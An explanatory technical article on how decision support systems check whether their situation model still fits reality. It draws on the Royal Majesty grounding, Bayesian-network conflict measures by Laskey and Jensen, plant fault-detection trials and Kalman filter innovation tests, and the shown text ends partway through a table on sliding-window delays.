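# How decision support systems check whether their model of the situation still holds

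## What a situation model is and how it goes wrong

A decision support system is software that informs or advises a person who makes the final decision. Examples include a hospital program that ranks possible diagnoses and the electronic map on a ship's bridge. The software has no direct access to the patient or the sea, so it works from a situation model, an internal representation of what is present, what state it is in and how it will develop. The information on the operator's screen comes from that model.

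A situation model can stop fitting the situation while the software runs as programmed, without crashing or showing an error message. Engineers therefore add a self-assessment to some systems, an automatic judgment of whether the system's own model or advice should currently be trusted.

The model has three parts. The current state is a set of values for the things the model tracks, such as a ship's position, heading and speed, or a patient's symptoms and test results. The assumed relationships are the rules that connect those values, such as that a ship moves along its heading at its measured speed, or that a certain disease causes fever in most patients. The projection is what the software predicts by applying those rules to the current state, such as the ship's position an hour from now. A wrong value in the current state may last only until the next good measurement, but a wrong relationship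 stays in place and keeps causing errors in later projections.

Human factors researchers divide a person's grasp of a situation similarly. Mica Endsley's 1995 definition of situation awareness, as given in IEEE's *Situational Awareness*, covers perceiving the elements of the surroundings, comprehending their meaning and projecting their likely future status. An operator therefore has a situation model too. If the operator's model comes entirely from the system's display, it will share the errors in the system's model, and comparing the two won't reveal them.

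### Confidence inside a small world

No modeler can include everything that might matter. *Conflict and Surprise* (Laskey, 2013), which dates back to 1991, uses the statistician Leonard Savage's term "small world" for the restricted set of propositions that a model covers. The relationships in a small world often hold only under background conditions that the model does not represent. A medical program may confidently misdiagnose a patient whose disease is missing from its list. A threat assessment system will treat "ghost targets" on a radar screen as real if its knowledge base does not describe the jamming device that creates them. Weather that the designers did not foresee can disturb a navigation system's sensors and send it off course.

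In Laskey's notation the software reasons with an assessed model, Pᵃ, and

Pᵃ(x) = P(x | q)

Here x is any combination of facts inside the small world, P is the fuller probability distribution that the expert behind the model would give after thinking about a larger world, and q is the statement that all the background assumptions hold. The vertical bar means "given". Every probability on the screen is therefore conditional on q, although the screen does not show this. The software does not compute the probability of q, because q is not among its variables.

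For example, suppose a diagnosis program includes only two diseases, A and B, and gives each a 50 percent probability before it has any information about the patient. The patient's findings have a probability of 1 in 1,000 under A and 1 in 100,000 under B. Bayes' rule weights each disease by how probable it makes the findings, so A gets 99 percent. The arithmetic is right, but the findings are improbable under both diseases. The rule only compares the diseases in the program with each other, and their probabilities must add up to 100 percent. Now suppose 1 percent of such patients have a third disease, C, which produces these findings half the time. A program that included C would give it 91 percent and A 9 percent.

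Laskey gives the general form. Let ε be the small probability, before any evidence, that q is false, and let Pᵒ be the model that would apply in that case. After evidence e, the probability that q is false becomes ε*, where

ε* / (1 − ε*) = [ε / (1 − ε)] × [Pᵒ(e) / Pᵃ(e)]

In the example, ε is 0.01 and the findings are about 990 times as probable under Pᵒ as under Pᵃ, so ε* is 0.91. The model suits 99 patients in a hundred, but it is probably wrong for this one. The program derives its 99 percent from the same findings that indicate the model is wrong.

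The formula is not yet a usable test because it requires Pᵒ(e), and modelers adopt a small world to avoid building Pᵒ. Laskey's conflict measure gets around this problem by using a deliberately crude alternative model. Its modest aim is to let even a system that cannot repair its own model alert the user that the model may not apply.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of June 10, 1995, the passenger ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought it was about 17 miles away, in the shipping lane. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The weather was clear, and all the navigation equipment worked except for one cable connection. The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Grounding of the Panamanian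 Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), reconstructs how a ship with a modern bridge could go so far off course without anyone aboard noticing.

The bridge had a central console that combined radar, an electronic map and an autopilot, the NACOS 25. The autopilot went beyond giving advice and steered the ship itself, but the officers used the map and the alarms to decide whether to step in. The autopilot took coordinates from a GPS receiver, and heading and speed from the ship's own instruments. It compared the coordinates with the planned track and steered to cancel the effect of wind and current. All of this relied on the assumption that the receiver's coordinates came from satellites.

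About 52 minutes after departure, the receiver's antenna cable separated at its connection. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, calculating each new position from the last known one using compass heading and speed, with no allowance for wind or sideways current. The autopilot continued to use the coordinates as if they were satellite fixes. The officers could perceive no change on the console. The map still showed the ship on its track, and when the master left the bridge for the last time, about 15 minutes before the grounding, he was satisfied with what it showed. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the same receiver, so the plots could not reveal that the map was wrong.

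The autopilot checked itself by continuously calculating a dead-reckoned position, comparing it with the receiver's coordinates and sounding an alarm if the two were more than 200 meters apart. While the receiver had satellite data, this comparison could reveal an error. After the cable failed, both positions came from the same compass and speed log, so they stayed within 200 meters of each other while the error in both grew to 17 miles. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995), a letter sent to shipping organizations two months after the accident, describes the two positions as virtually identical and the result as a "silent" failure.

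A useful check on GPS needed a source with different weaknesses, such as the ship's Loran-C, a radio navigation system that used stations on land. Loran-C showed the correct position at the grounding site, and NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned during the voyage. Near the American coast, the officers expected it to agree with GPS to within about 500 meters. But the autopilot accepted only one receiver at a time and could not compare the two or show them together. NTSB concludes that the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared independent receivers and sounded an alarm when they disagreed. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers by hand at 17:00 and 18:00 and found a difference of about a mile. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because at about 19:20 the ship probably passed a buoy some 15 miles from the one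 he thought it was. NTSB found that nobody was deliberately cross-checking them.

A second clue was in the automatic logger at the back of the bridge, which took its course and speed from the GPS receiver. After the cable failed, it recorded courses of 197° and 000° and a speed of 12.7 knots, hour after hour, while the compass held about 336°. A few lines of code comparing the logged course with the compass would have found a gap of at least 24° on the first afternoon.

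People on the bridge had evidence as well. That evening the lookouts reported red lights where none should have been visible, and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing further. He had also failed to find an expected buoy but told the master he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track".

### Five kinds of failure

The Royal Majesty is an unusually useful case because a single voyage shows each of the main ways a situation model goes wrong.

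Faulty or stale input puts a false value into the current state. The receiver kept sending coordinates after it had lost the satellite signal. It marked them as invalid in the data stream, but the autopilot's software did not read the mark.

Wrong parameters are incorrect values in an otherwise sound rule. The officers normally set the alarm on the ship's depth sounder to go off when there was less than 3 meters of water under the keel. On this voyage it was set to 0, the setting the crew used in harbor to keep it from sounding all the time. The NTSB estimates that the usual setting might have warned the officer on watch as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

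A missing possibility is a situation that the small world does not contain. Engineers at STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blank fields, stop transmitting or repeat an unchanging position. They did not expect a device that identified itself as GPS to send moving coordinates from dead reckoning. Raytheon, which made the receiver, expected the autopilot to read the mark that flagged the data as invalid. Each design was reasonable by itself, but the industry's data standard had no mode code for dead reckoning that would have forced the two companies to notice that their assumptions differed.

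When the dynamics change, the situation develops by a different rule from the one in the model. The NTSB calculated that the wind, which averaged about 16 knots from the east-northeast, could create a current that carried the ship west-southwest at 0.32 knots, or about 8 miles a day. The wind also pushed directly on the tall superstructure. The autopilot corrected for these effects while it received satellite fixes. Without them, it projected the ship's position as if wind and current did not move the ship.

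A system can also fail because it is used in conditions it was not designed for. Raytheon designed the Royal Majesty's receiver as a stand-alone device in the mid to late 1980s, before the satellite system was fully operational, when a fallback to dead reckoning made sense. Its warnings were a series of chirps lasting one second in total and the letters SOL and DR on a screen about three inches high, which suited a navigator standing in front of it. On the ship, however, the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch spent most of his time. It also had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected it.

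These categories overlap, and a single cause can produce several of them, as the cable did. They are still worth separating because the remedies differ. A crew can switch to another receiver or correct a setting within seconds, but if the model leaves out a possibility, they need a different model, and if the system is outside its intended conditions, they may need to stop using it. The problems also develop at different speeds. A model mismatch occurs when the situation breaks one of the model's assumptions, and it can begin in an instant, as it did here. Model degradation is a gradual loss of fit, as when a hospital's patients come to differ from those whose records engineers used to build its software.

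### Trust and reliance

How much harm a wrong model does depends on what the operator does with its output. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people work with automated systems, Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, while reliance is the behavior of using the system or following its advice. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but work by hand because there is no time to engage it, or may doubt the controller but use it because they doubt themselves more.

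Over-reliance means following the system where its capability does not justify it, and under-reliance means setting it aside where it would have helped. Lee and See call these misuse and disuse, and connect them with overtrust and distrust. Among their examples of misuse is the Royal Majesty. For disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Disuse can reinforce itself because people learn what automation can do largely by watching it work, so they have little chance to regain trust in a system they leave switched off.

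Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Lee and See describe three properties of the trust that supports it. Calibration is how well the level of trust matches the system's capability. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes; it is poor if a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. The officers' trust in GPS reasonably reflected three and a half years in which the equipment had worked well, and the NTSB thinks they may have concluded from this record that a second source of position was unnecessary. But their trust lacked specificity in time. The system's capability had collapsed within an hour of leaving port, and their trust still reflected the average of the preceding years.

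No operator can meet the standard in every case, and Lee and See accept that relying on an imperfect system may be sensible even though some outcomes will be wrong. They advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, partly by showing how the system's performance depends on the situation. A self-assessment can supply that information, but operators may also come to rely on the self-assessment itself. On the Royal Majesty, the primary sign of the receiver's condition was the pair of codes on its screen, and the 200-meter alarm was a backup. The NTSB found that the officers had come to depend on the backup alone, a pattern that the researchers Wiener and Curry had named "primary/backup inversion" in 1980. The officers assumed the position was good as long as the alarm stayed silent.

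The manufacturer, STN Atlas, had anticipated the loss of vigilance. It warned in its manual that a navigator who oversees a faultless system may lose interest in overseeing it, and suggested that a later generation of equipment should supervise the navigation automatically.

### From expectation to decision

Automatic supervision of a situation model has six steps: expectation, comparison, warning signal, verdict, display and the operator's decision. The alarm on the Royal Majesty had gone through all six on earlier voyages, during what the crew called "chopping". The GPS position occasionally became unreliable and the map on the radar screen jumped about, probably because something blocked the antenna's view of the satellites or the atmosphere disturbed the signal.

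The system compared the coordinates that the receiver had just sent with the position expected from the autopilot's dead reckoning. Under a fixed rule, any difference of more than 200 meters counted as a position discrepancy that needed the officers' immediate attention. A loud alarm then sounded, and a position warning appeared on every console and radar screen. The officer on watch had to decide what to do. If an officer acknowledged the alarm first, the autopilot accepted the bad coordinates, so the officers learned by trial and error to switch it to a mode that held a chosen course before acknowledging the alarm.

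## Testing whether the evidence fits the model

The autopilot on the Royal Majesty compared two values for the same quantity, the ship's position. A diagnostic program usually has only one value for each quantity, but it can test whether different findings, such as a fever, a blood count and an X-ray, make sense together, even if each looks ordinary by itself.

Suppose a plant's decision support system has a model with only two states, normal with probability 0.9 and leak with probability 0.1. A tank gauge shows a steady level with probability 0.98 in the normal state and 0.05 during a leak. A pressure gauge shows a drop with probability 0.01 in the normal state and 0.7 during a leak. The two readings are independent within each state.

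One day the level is steady and the pressure drops. Bayes' rule gives normal a weight of 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.00882 and leak a weight of 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.0035. Dividing each weight by the sum of the two gives 72 percent for normal and 28 percent for leak. To an operator this looks like ordinary uncertainty between two states, but the readings fit neither, because a normal plant shows a pressure drop only 1 percent of the time and a leaking one keeps a steady level only 5 percent of the time.

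### Why a low probability is not enough

The sum of the two weights, 0.01232, is the probability that the model gave this pair of readings before they arrived. Detailed evidence is always improbable, even when the model is correct. A system that distrusted its model whenever this probability fell below a fixed limit would therefore distrust a correct model merely because the evidence came in many pieces. *A Probabilistic Reasoning Environment* (Laskey, 2013; originally 1990) gives the example of a weighted coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The most likely sequence of ten tosses is ten heads, but its probability is only 0.35. For 100 tosses, the most likely sequence has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

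The test therefore has to take into account what else could have happened. In that paper, Laskey proposed dividing the probability of the observed evidence by the average probability the evidence would have if the model were correct. For the ten tosses the average is 0.137, so ten heads is about 2.5 times as probable as the average and gives no cause for suspicion. For the tank and pressure gauges the average is 0.77, and the observed pair is about a sixtieth as probable as that.

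J. D. F. Habbema had suggested another test in 1976, for medical diagnosis. As Laskey describes it, the modeler defines a set of surprising observations in advance. Each observation in the set must be less probable than every observation outside it, and the total probability of the set must stay below a threshold, α. Any case that falls in the set gets extra attention. This is equivalent to computing the surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes no more probable than the one observed, and checking whether it is below α. Habbema thought a threshold between 1 and 10 percent realistic, according to *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict* (Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues, 1990).

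The two gauges can produce four pairs of readings. A steady level with a pressure drop has a probability of 1.2 percent, a falling level without a drop 4.6 percent, a falling level with a drop 6.7 percent, and a steady level without a drop 87.5 percent. Pairs count as surprising, starting with the least likely, as long as their combined probability stays within the threshold. At a threshold of 5 percent, only the observed pair, a steady level with a drop, is surprising. At 10 percent, a falling level without a drop is too. At 1 percent, no pair of readings could raise suspicion.

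Habbema's test has a clear meaning, because a correct model will produce a surprising case less often than α. But the program must compare the observed combination of findings with all the others. Twenty yes-or-no findings have more than a million combinations, and each further finding doubles the number. Jensen and colleagues consider the calculation intractable in general, and Laskey concluded the same about her own 1990 proposal.

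### The conflict measure

Jensen and colleagues found a test that needs the probability of only one combination, the one observed. They reasoned that findings from a coherent case should support one another. If a patient has an infection, the fever makes a raised blood count more probable. The probability of all the findings together should then be higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Their conflict measure compares the two:

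conf(x₁, …, xₙ) = log₂ [ P(x₁) × … × P(xₙ) / P(x₁, …, xₙ) ]

The numerator is the probability the findings would have if they were unrelated, and the denominator is their probability under the model. A positive value indicates a possible conflict. The value is measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the ratio.

In the tank example, the overall probability of a steady level is 0.887 and that of a pressure drop is 0.079. Their product, 0.0701, is 5.7 times the model's joint probability for the two readings, 0.01232, which gives a conflict of 2.5 bits. Readings that tend to occur together get a negative value, such as −2.9 bits for a falling level with a pressure drop.

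The measure takes almost no extra computation. The program has the separate probabilities before any evidence arrives. It can calculate the joint probability as findings arrive by multiplying the probability of the first finding by that of the second given the first, and so on. Updating the model produces these numbers anyway. Jensen and colleagues added the measure to HUGIN, software for Bayesian networks (graphs whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which others), and found the extra time and memory negligible.

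The measure can also be used to locate a conflict, because the total for a set of findings equals the conflict within each group of findings plus the conflict between the groups. Jensen and colleagues did this in a test on MUNIN, a system for diagnosing muscle and nerve disorders. They asked the model's builder, Steen Andreassen, for a complete set of normal findings for one muscle. They expected little or no conflict but got 23.3 bits. Breaking down the total led them to two conflicting findings, one of them an amplitude of 200 microvolts. Andreassen realized he had given them the wrong number and that it should have been 540. With the correction, the conflict fell to −1.5 bits.

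Nobody had planted that error, which makes the result more persuasive than a staged test. The typical findings of a muscle disease, moderate proximal myopathy, then gave strongly negative values, as they should. When the researchers combined the diagnosis of myopathy with a healthy person's findings, the measure showed that the diagnosis conflicted with the findings as a whole. However, the test covered only a handful of typical cases on one part of one network, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet know what a particular positive value meant.

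### Straw models and Laskey's bound

Laskey's 1991 paper supplied part of the answer. She describes the true distribution of cases as a mixture:

P(x) = (1 − ε) Pᵃ(x) + ε Pᵒ(x)

As before, Pᵃ is the assessed model, Pᵒ the unknown one that would apply if its background assumptions failed, and ε the small probability that they do. In place of Pᵒ, Laskey uses a straw model, Pˢ, a simple rival that nobody needs to believe. It only has to fit better than the assessed model in cases where the assessed model fails. For evidence e, her measure is

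c = log₂ [ Pˢ(e) / Pᵃ(e) ]

Jensen and colleagues' measure is the special case in which the straw model treats all the findings as unrelated. Laskey calls c an "index of surprise", which is easy to confuse with Habbema's surprise index. Habbema's index adds up probabilities under one model and is close to zero for suspicious evidence. Laskey's index compares two models on the observed evidence and is large for suspicious evidence.

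She then proves that if the assessed model is correct, the probability that c exceeds K bits is below 2⁻ᴷ. Any possible evidence for which c would exceed K is more than 2ᴷ times as probable under the straw model as under the assessed model. The total probability of all such evidence under the straw model cannot be more than 1, so its total under the assessed model must be less than 2⁻ᴷ.

The bound is about 1 in 10 million for MUNIN's 23.3 bits. For the 2.5 bits in the tank example it is 18 percent, although the exact figure is 1.2 percent, because only one of the four pairs of readings produces that much conflict. The bound holds for any straw model, provided the designer chooses it before the evidence arrives, because a model written afterwards can be made to fit the evidence exactly.

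A designer who uses the bound to set an alarm has to account for how often the system checks. At a threshold of 10 bits, a correct model gives a false alarm in fewer than 1 in 1,024 checks, but a system that checks every second could average 84 false alarms a day. The bound also doesn't give the probability that the model is wrong in a particular case, which depends on ε and on how well the unknown Pᵒ would explain the evidence.

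### A rare case or an uncovered one

High conflict can mean that the situation is unusual but within the model's scope, such as a leak during which the level happens to stay steady, or that it is outside the model, such as a broken pressure gauge. *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction* (Kim and Valtorta, 2013), a conference paper from 1995, gives the hypothetical example of a program for classifying geological samples that receives data from the moon. The program would report that the data were very improbable, but a naive user could not tell whether the sample was a rare earthly rock or something the program was not built to handle.

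Laskey suggests looking for another finding that is probable under the rare explanation and improbable otherwise. In the tank example, suppose there is a humidity sensor near the pipes whose alarm sounds with probability 0.6 during a leak and 0.01 in the normal state. The sensor may or may not sound:

| Humidity sensor | Normal | Leak | Conflict (bits) | Gain for leak (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
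| Not yet checked | 72% | 28% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Alarm | 4% | 96% | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| No alarm | 86% | 14% | 2.7 | 0.5 |

The last column applies a test by Jensen and colleagues. A hypothesis h explains the conflict away if

log₂ [ P(h | e) / P(h) ] > conf(e)

The left side measures how much the evidence has raised the probability of h. The inequality holds exactly when adding h to the findings, as if someone had observed it, would make the total conflict negative. After an alarm, the probability of the leak has risen from 10 to 96 percent, a gain of 3.3 bits, which exceeds the remaining conflict of 1.1 bits. The leak therefore explains the readings, and the model covers this case even though it is rare.

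Without an alarm, neither state explains the conflict. The leak has gained only 0.5 bits against 2.7, and the probability of normal is slightly lower than it was before any readings. A failed pressure gauge would produce this pattern, but the model does not include that possibility. Meanwhile, the percentage on the operator's screen has risen from 72 to 86, so the situation seems clearer. The plant may well be normal, but the operator would not learn that one of its gauges probably needs repair.

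A hypothesis can explain a conflict and still be improbable. Jensen and colleagues illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes, whose burglar alarm has gone off although a seismometer in his house shows no vibration. The conflict between the two readings is 4.5 bits. They add a flood to the model, with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. The readings raise the flood's probability only to about 5 percent, but that is a gain of 5.6 bits, enough to explain the conflict. Holmes then sees heavy rain outside, which raises the probability of a flood to 84 percent.

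*Analyses in Bayesian Networks* (Kjærulff, 2005), a set of lecture slides, uses the same story and shows why the usual output doesn't help. After both readings, the model gives burglary a probability of 38 percent, which looks unremarkable. Kjærulff puts the conflict at 3.0, but his numbers fit a natural logarithm, so the value in bits would be about 4.3. Anyone who borrows a threshold from another system needs to check which logarithm that system uses.

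### Rebuttals

The designers of MUNIN had tried to cover unforeseen cases by adding a state called "other" to some variables. Nobody could say how probable a given finding would be under "other", since it could stand for anything. The designers set these probabilities by feeding the network contradictory data and adjusting the values until "other" became probable when it should. Jensen and colleagues add that these states can also greatly increase the amount of computation the network needs.

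Laskey's approach ties each exception to a particular rule in the model. She calls a condition under which a rule does not apply a "rebuttal", a term she takes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. For example, "the pressure gauge has failed" is a rebuttal to the rule connecting the plant's state with the pressure reading. In her 1990 design, each rule has a list of its most important rebuttals, and observing one of them prompts the system to revise its model. Less important exceptions are left off the list, but the system can find some of them by repeating the reasoning that produced the rule, and others by searching further. It cannot find exceptions that appear nowhere in its knowledge base.

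The 1991 paper adds a general rebuttal, which allows for the possibility that a rule has failed without describing how. If the rebuttal is true, the variable no longer responds to its causes and follows some simple distribution instead. Suppose a failed pressure gauge shows a drop half the time, whatever the plant is doing. To weigh the evidence for failure, the system takes each state's current probability, multiplies it by 0.5, divides by the probability of a drop in that state, and adds the results. After the first two readings this gives

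0.716 × 0.5 / 0.01 + 0.284 × 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 36

The readings are therefore 36 times as probable if the gauge has failed as if it works. This factor rises to 43 if the humidity sensor does not sound an alarm and falls to 2.7 if it does. If 1 percent of such gauges are faulty, the probability of failure is 30 percent without the alarm and 3 percent with it. The conflict measure separated these cases less sharply, at 2.7 bits without the alarm and 1.1 bits with it, because its straw model does not represent a broken gauge.

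The same calculation for a level gauge stuck at "steady" gives 3.6 without the alarm and 19 with it. If 1 percent of level gauges stick, the chance of a stuck gauge is 16 percent in the case where the leak seemed to explain everything. A hypothesis that explains away a conflict is only the best explanation within the model, and a fault outside the model may also be present.

A complete set of general rebuttals doubles the number of variables in the network. Laskey's shortcut avoids this, but it generally takes about as much computing unless the system monitors only a few preselected combinations. The shortcut is exact only when the model has a single rebuttal. If there are others, it is a good approximation only while they are all improbable.

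### Deciding whether to revise the model

A suspicious result may not be worth acting on. *Metareasoning and the problem of small worlds* (Laskey and Lehner, 1994) treats building and revising small-world models as a separate decision problem, one level above the decisions that the models support. In the tank example, suppose inspecting the pressure gauge means a loss of 1 unit and overlooking a failed one means a loss of 20. At a 30 percent chance of failure, the expected loss from doing nothing is 6 units, so the inspection is worthwhile. At 3 percent it is 0.6 units, less than the loss from inspecting, so the operator should leave the gauge alone.

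The calculation is easy here because the rebuttal already specifies the alternative. In general, though, Laskey pointed out in 1991 that calculating exactly whether to revise a model would require revising it first. Her 1990 paper offers rules of thumb for where to look, such as starting with the exceptions that were most probable to begin with, those that would change the system's conclusion most, or those that are easiest to check. She also notes that a system that revises its model too rarely will keep using one that has clearly failed, while one that revises too readily will spend all its effort looking for a better model and none on acting on the one it has.

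Laskey (2013), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, a paper from the early 1990s, analyzes a simple procedure for a reasoner that can hold only two models at a time. The reasoner makes forecasts with its current model, picks an alternative, and keeps whichever is more probable given all the data so far. Laskey proves that the forecasts will converge on those of the correct model if the set of candidates is finite and includes the correct model, and the search returns to every candidate infinitely often. The result does not show how long this takes, and the reasoner has to remember all its past data to score each new candidate. To forecast well in the short term, she says, the reasoner needs diagnostics that suggest which alternatives to try, and she refers to her 1991 paper for these.

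### Building a straw model by abstraction

Designing a straw model by hand takes time, but Kim and Valtorta wrote a program that does it automatically. An expert first marks which variables in a diagnostic network are targets, such as diseases, and which are evidence, such as symptoms and test results. The program removes all other variables, such as age and gender. It then links every target directly to every evidence variable and computes the new model's probabilities from the original network. The new model is coarser than the original, but it can fit better when a patient doesn't match the original's assumptions about the removed variables.

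Their main example is a fictitious network for breast and liver cancer, which associates a positive breast examination with women and diabetes with men. One patient has both findings and a positive X-ray. The network gives the three findings together a probability of 0.0388. If they were unrelated, the probability would be 0.0227, so the original conflict measure is −0.8 bits, which indicates no conflict. The coarser model gives them a probability of 0.0551, and comparing the network with this model instead yields +0.5 bits, which indicates a conflict.

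The X-ray accounts for the difference. The original measure would also be positive, at about 0.5 bits, for the breast examination and diabetes alone. But either cancer can produce a positive X-ray, so the X-ray agrees with both findings, and this outweighs the disagreement between them.

The example shows that one straw model can react where another does not, but half a bit is very weak evidence. Under Laskey's bound, a correct model could exceed half a bit as much as 70 percent of the time. Kim and Valtorta misquote this bound as an exact probability. The combination is also not very unusual, since according to the network it occurs in nearly 4 percent of patients. Kim and Valtorta call for tests on more realistic networks and accept that their straw model will not be the better one in every situation.

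### False alarms and blind spots

Jensen and colleagues expected findings from a normal case to give a negative conflict value. Laskey constructed a counterexample with two variables, each with three possible values, in which a correct model produces positive conflict with probability 0.55, though never more than 0.03 bits. The variables are almost unrelated, so the measure stays close to zero and its sign means little. When the model is correct, the conflict is never positive on average. The example shows that an alarm should not trigger on every positive value, but it is not evidence against a threshold of several bits.

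Strongly related findings can cause the opposite problem by hiding a real conflict, as *On-line Alert Systems for Production Plants* (Nielsen and Jensen, 2006) shows. Suppose the sensors within each of two groups agree so well that each group contributes −10 to the score, while disagreement between the groups adds 8. The total is −12, so a threshold at zero would miss the disagreement. A single finding, however bizarre, always scores zero because the top and bottom of the fraction are the same.

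More fundamentally, a straw model detects only failures that resemble the ones its designer had in mind. Laskey's bound limits false alarms for any straw model, even a useless one, but doesn't guarantee that the model will detect real failures. The original conflict measure checks for disagreement among findings. On the Royal Majesty, the receiver's coordinates and the autopilot's own estimate agreed almost perfectly while both were miles off, so the measure would have shown strong agreement between them until the ship reached the shoal.

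Statisticians have since developed measures that test one variable at a time by comparing what different parts of a model imply about its value. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (2013) reviews several of them. O'Hagan's 2003 measure is high when the values implied by two parts of the model barely overlap. Bayarri and Castellanos compared it with other methods in 2007 and found that only their own method and one by Marshall and Spiegelhalter detected conflict consistently. They objected, among other things, that O'Hagan's measure uses the same data to form the expectation and to test it, so it signals conflict too rarely. Dahl, Gåsemyr and Natvig responded with a version that splits the data.

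### Trials on plant data

Nielsen and Jensen tested the conflict measure on records from a coal-fired power plant. They had planned a system that would recognize specific faults, but the engineers could not list the possible faults or say how each would show up in the readings, and faults were too rare to learn from. So they modeled only normal operation, using 9,600 snapshots of 87 readings taken while the plant ran at 90 to 100 percent of capacity.

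They then played back recordings of two real faults as if they were live, without knowing in advance what had happened. In one, the pipe that fed coal into the plant became blocked. The conflict turned positive at observation 1,136 and stayed there, and the engineers placed the blockage between observations 1,100 and 1,144. In the other, a temperature sensor was faulty. The measure indicated trouble from the first observation, and the engineers confirmed that the fault had begun before the recording did. A third recording covered a period when wet coal made the plant hard to control but nothing was broken. The conflict averaged −7.4, compared with about −20 in normal operation, so the measure was informative even below zero.

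To find the source of a conflict, Nielsen and Jensen remove the reading that contributes most to the total, recalculate, and repeat until the total falls below the threshold. In the tank example without the humidity alarm, this removes the pressure drop and leaves a total of −0.1 bits. With the alarm, it removes the steady level and leaves −2.9 bits. For the blocked pipe, their procedure selected the sensor for the coal's water content. The model had no variable for a blocked pipe, so the procedure could only select the reading that fitted worst with the others. For the faulty temperature sensor, it selected six signals, of which four were relevant and two were target settings rather than measurements.

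A second trial used simulated data from an oil production facility with 140 sensors. Large leaks and losses of efficiency caused clear jumps in the conflict, but it stayed negative throughout because the sensors were so strongly related. Small faults were much harder to see. Nielsen and Jensen therefore added a second test that looks for sudden changes in the conflict. It estimates the conflict's average and spread from recent values and again from somewhat older ones, then checks which estimate fits the newest values better. On the power plant data, this test reacted to the blocked pipe, but it also reacted when the operators routinely reduced the plant's load for a short time.

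Nielsen and Jensen ran the trials on HUGIN's software and do not report installing the alert system in a control room. Neither their study nor the MUNIN test measured whether people make better decisions when they can see the conflict value.

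## Comparing the model's predictions with what happens next

The conflict measure tests whether findings that have already arrived fit together. If a model predicts future measurements, the system can also test it by recording a prediction, waiting for the measurement and comparing the two. After an operator acts, a reactor advisory system can check whether the plant responds as the model predicted. Ships, aircraft and automated vehicles use tracking filters, programs that estimate something that changes, such as the position of the car ahead, from a series of noisy measurements. These filters make a new prediction before every measurement, so the comparison is continuous.

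### One cycle of a tracking filter

The standard tracking filter is the Kalman filter, which dates from 1960. It stores an estimate and a variance, which is the estimate's expected squared error. Suppose a gauge measures the level in a tank once a minute, and in the model the level stays constant apart from small random changes. The current estimate is 500 cm, with a variance of 5.76 cm².

The filter first predicts the next reading. The predicted level is again 500 cm, but the random changes raise its variance by 3.24, to 9. The gauge's own errors have a variance of 16. The difference between the reading and the prediction should therefore have a variance of 9 + 16 = 25, or a standard deviation of 5 cm.

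The innovation is the difference between a measurement and the model's prediction of it. If the model predicts 500 cm and the reading is 512.5 cm, the innovation is 12.5 cm.

Finally, the filter moves its estimate part of the way toward the reading. The fraction is the predicted variance of the level divided by the variance of the innovation, 9/25, or 0.36. The estimate rises by 4.5 cm to 504.5 cm, its variance falls back to 5.76, and the cycle starts again.

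With several quantities, the filter uses matrices:

γ = z − ẑ

S = H P Hᵀ + R

Here z is the measurement, ẑ is its predicted value, and γ is the innovation. P is the covariance matrix of the predicted state, which gives the variance of each quantity and describes how their errors vary together. H converts the state into the measurements it should produce, R is the covariance of the sensors' errors, and S is the covariance the innovation should have if the model is correct.

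### Scoring the innovation

An innovation of 12.5 cm would be trivial for a crude gauge and alarming for a precise one. The usual test therefore measures the innovation against its predicted covariance. The result is the normalized innovation squared:

ε = γᵀ S⁻¹ γ

For one measured quantity, the score is γ²/S. In the tank example, the reading of 512.5 cm is 2.5 standard deviations from the prediction, so its score is 156.25/25 = 6.25. If the filter's assumptions hold, including that all errors are Gaussian (follow a bell curve), the score follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are measured quantities. With one quantity, it averages 1 and exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time. The test flags the tank reading because its score is above 3.84.

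Even a correct filter exceeds the limit once in every 20 measurements. A radar that measures ten times a second would produce a false alarm every two seconds, so a single high score is rarely a good reason to interrupt an operator.

*Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (Griebel, Müller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a score based on the innovation, which is the difference between a measurement and the filter's prediction of it, from one that compares the filter's estimate with the true state. The second score is a more direct test, but it requires the true state, which is usually known only in simulation. The innovation is available in normal operation, but it covers only what the sensors measure. For example, if a filter estimates a car's speed from measurements of its position, an error in the speed stays hidden until it makes the predicted positions wrong.

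### Windows, cumulative sums and delay

Suppose the tank's next ten innovations are 7.5 cm each, or 1.5 standard deviations. Each scores 2.25 and passes. Their total is 22.5, which exceeds the 95 percent limit of 18.3 for ten measurements, so the series fails. A correct filter would reach a total of 22.5 in 1.3 percent of series of ten. The scores can be added because a correct filter's innovations are independent of one another.

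In practice, a filter often adds up the scores in a sliding window of the most recent measurements. This causes a delay, because at first the window still contains measurements from before the fault. The table assumes that scores averaged 1 before the fault and gives the number of measurements it takes for the average total to pass the limit:

| Average score after the fault | Window of 10 (limit 18.3) | Window of 35 (limit 49.8) |
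|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 7 | 12 |
| 1.5 | never | 30 |

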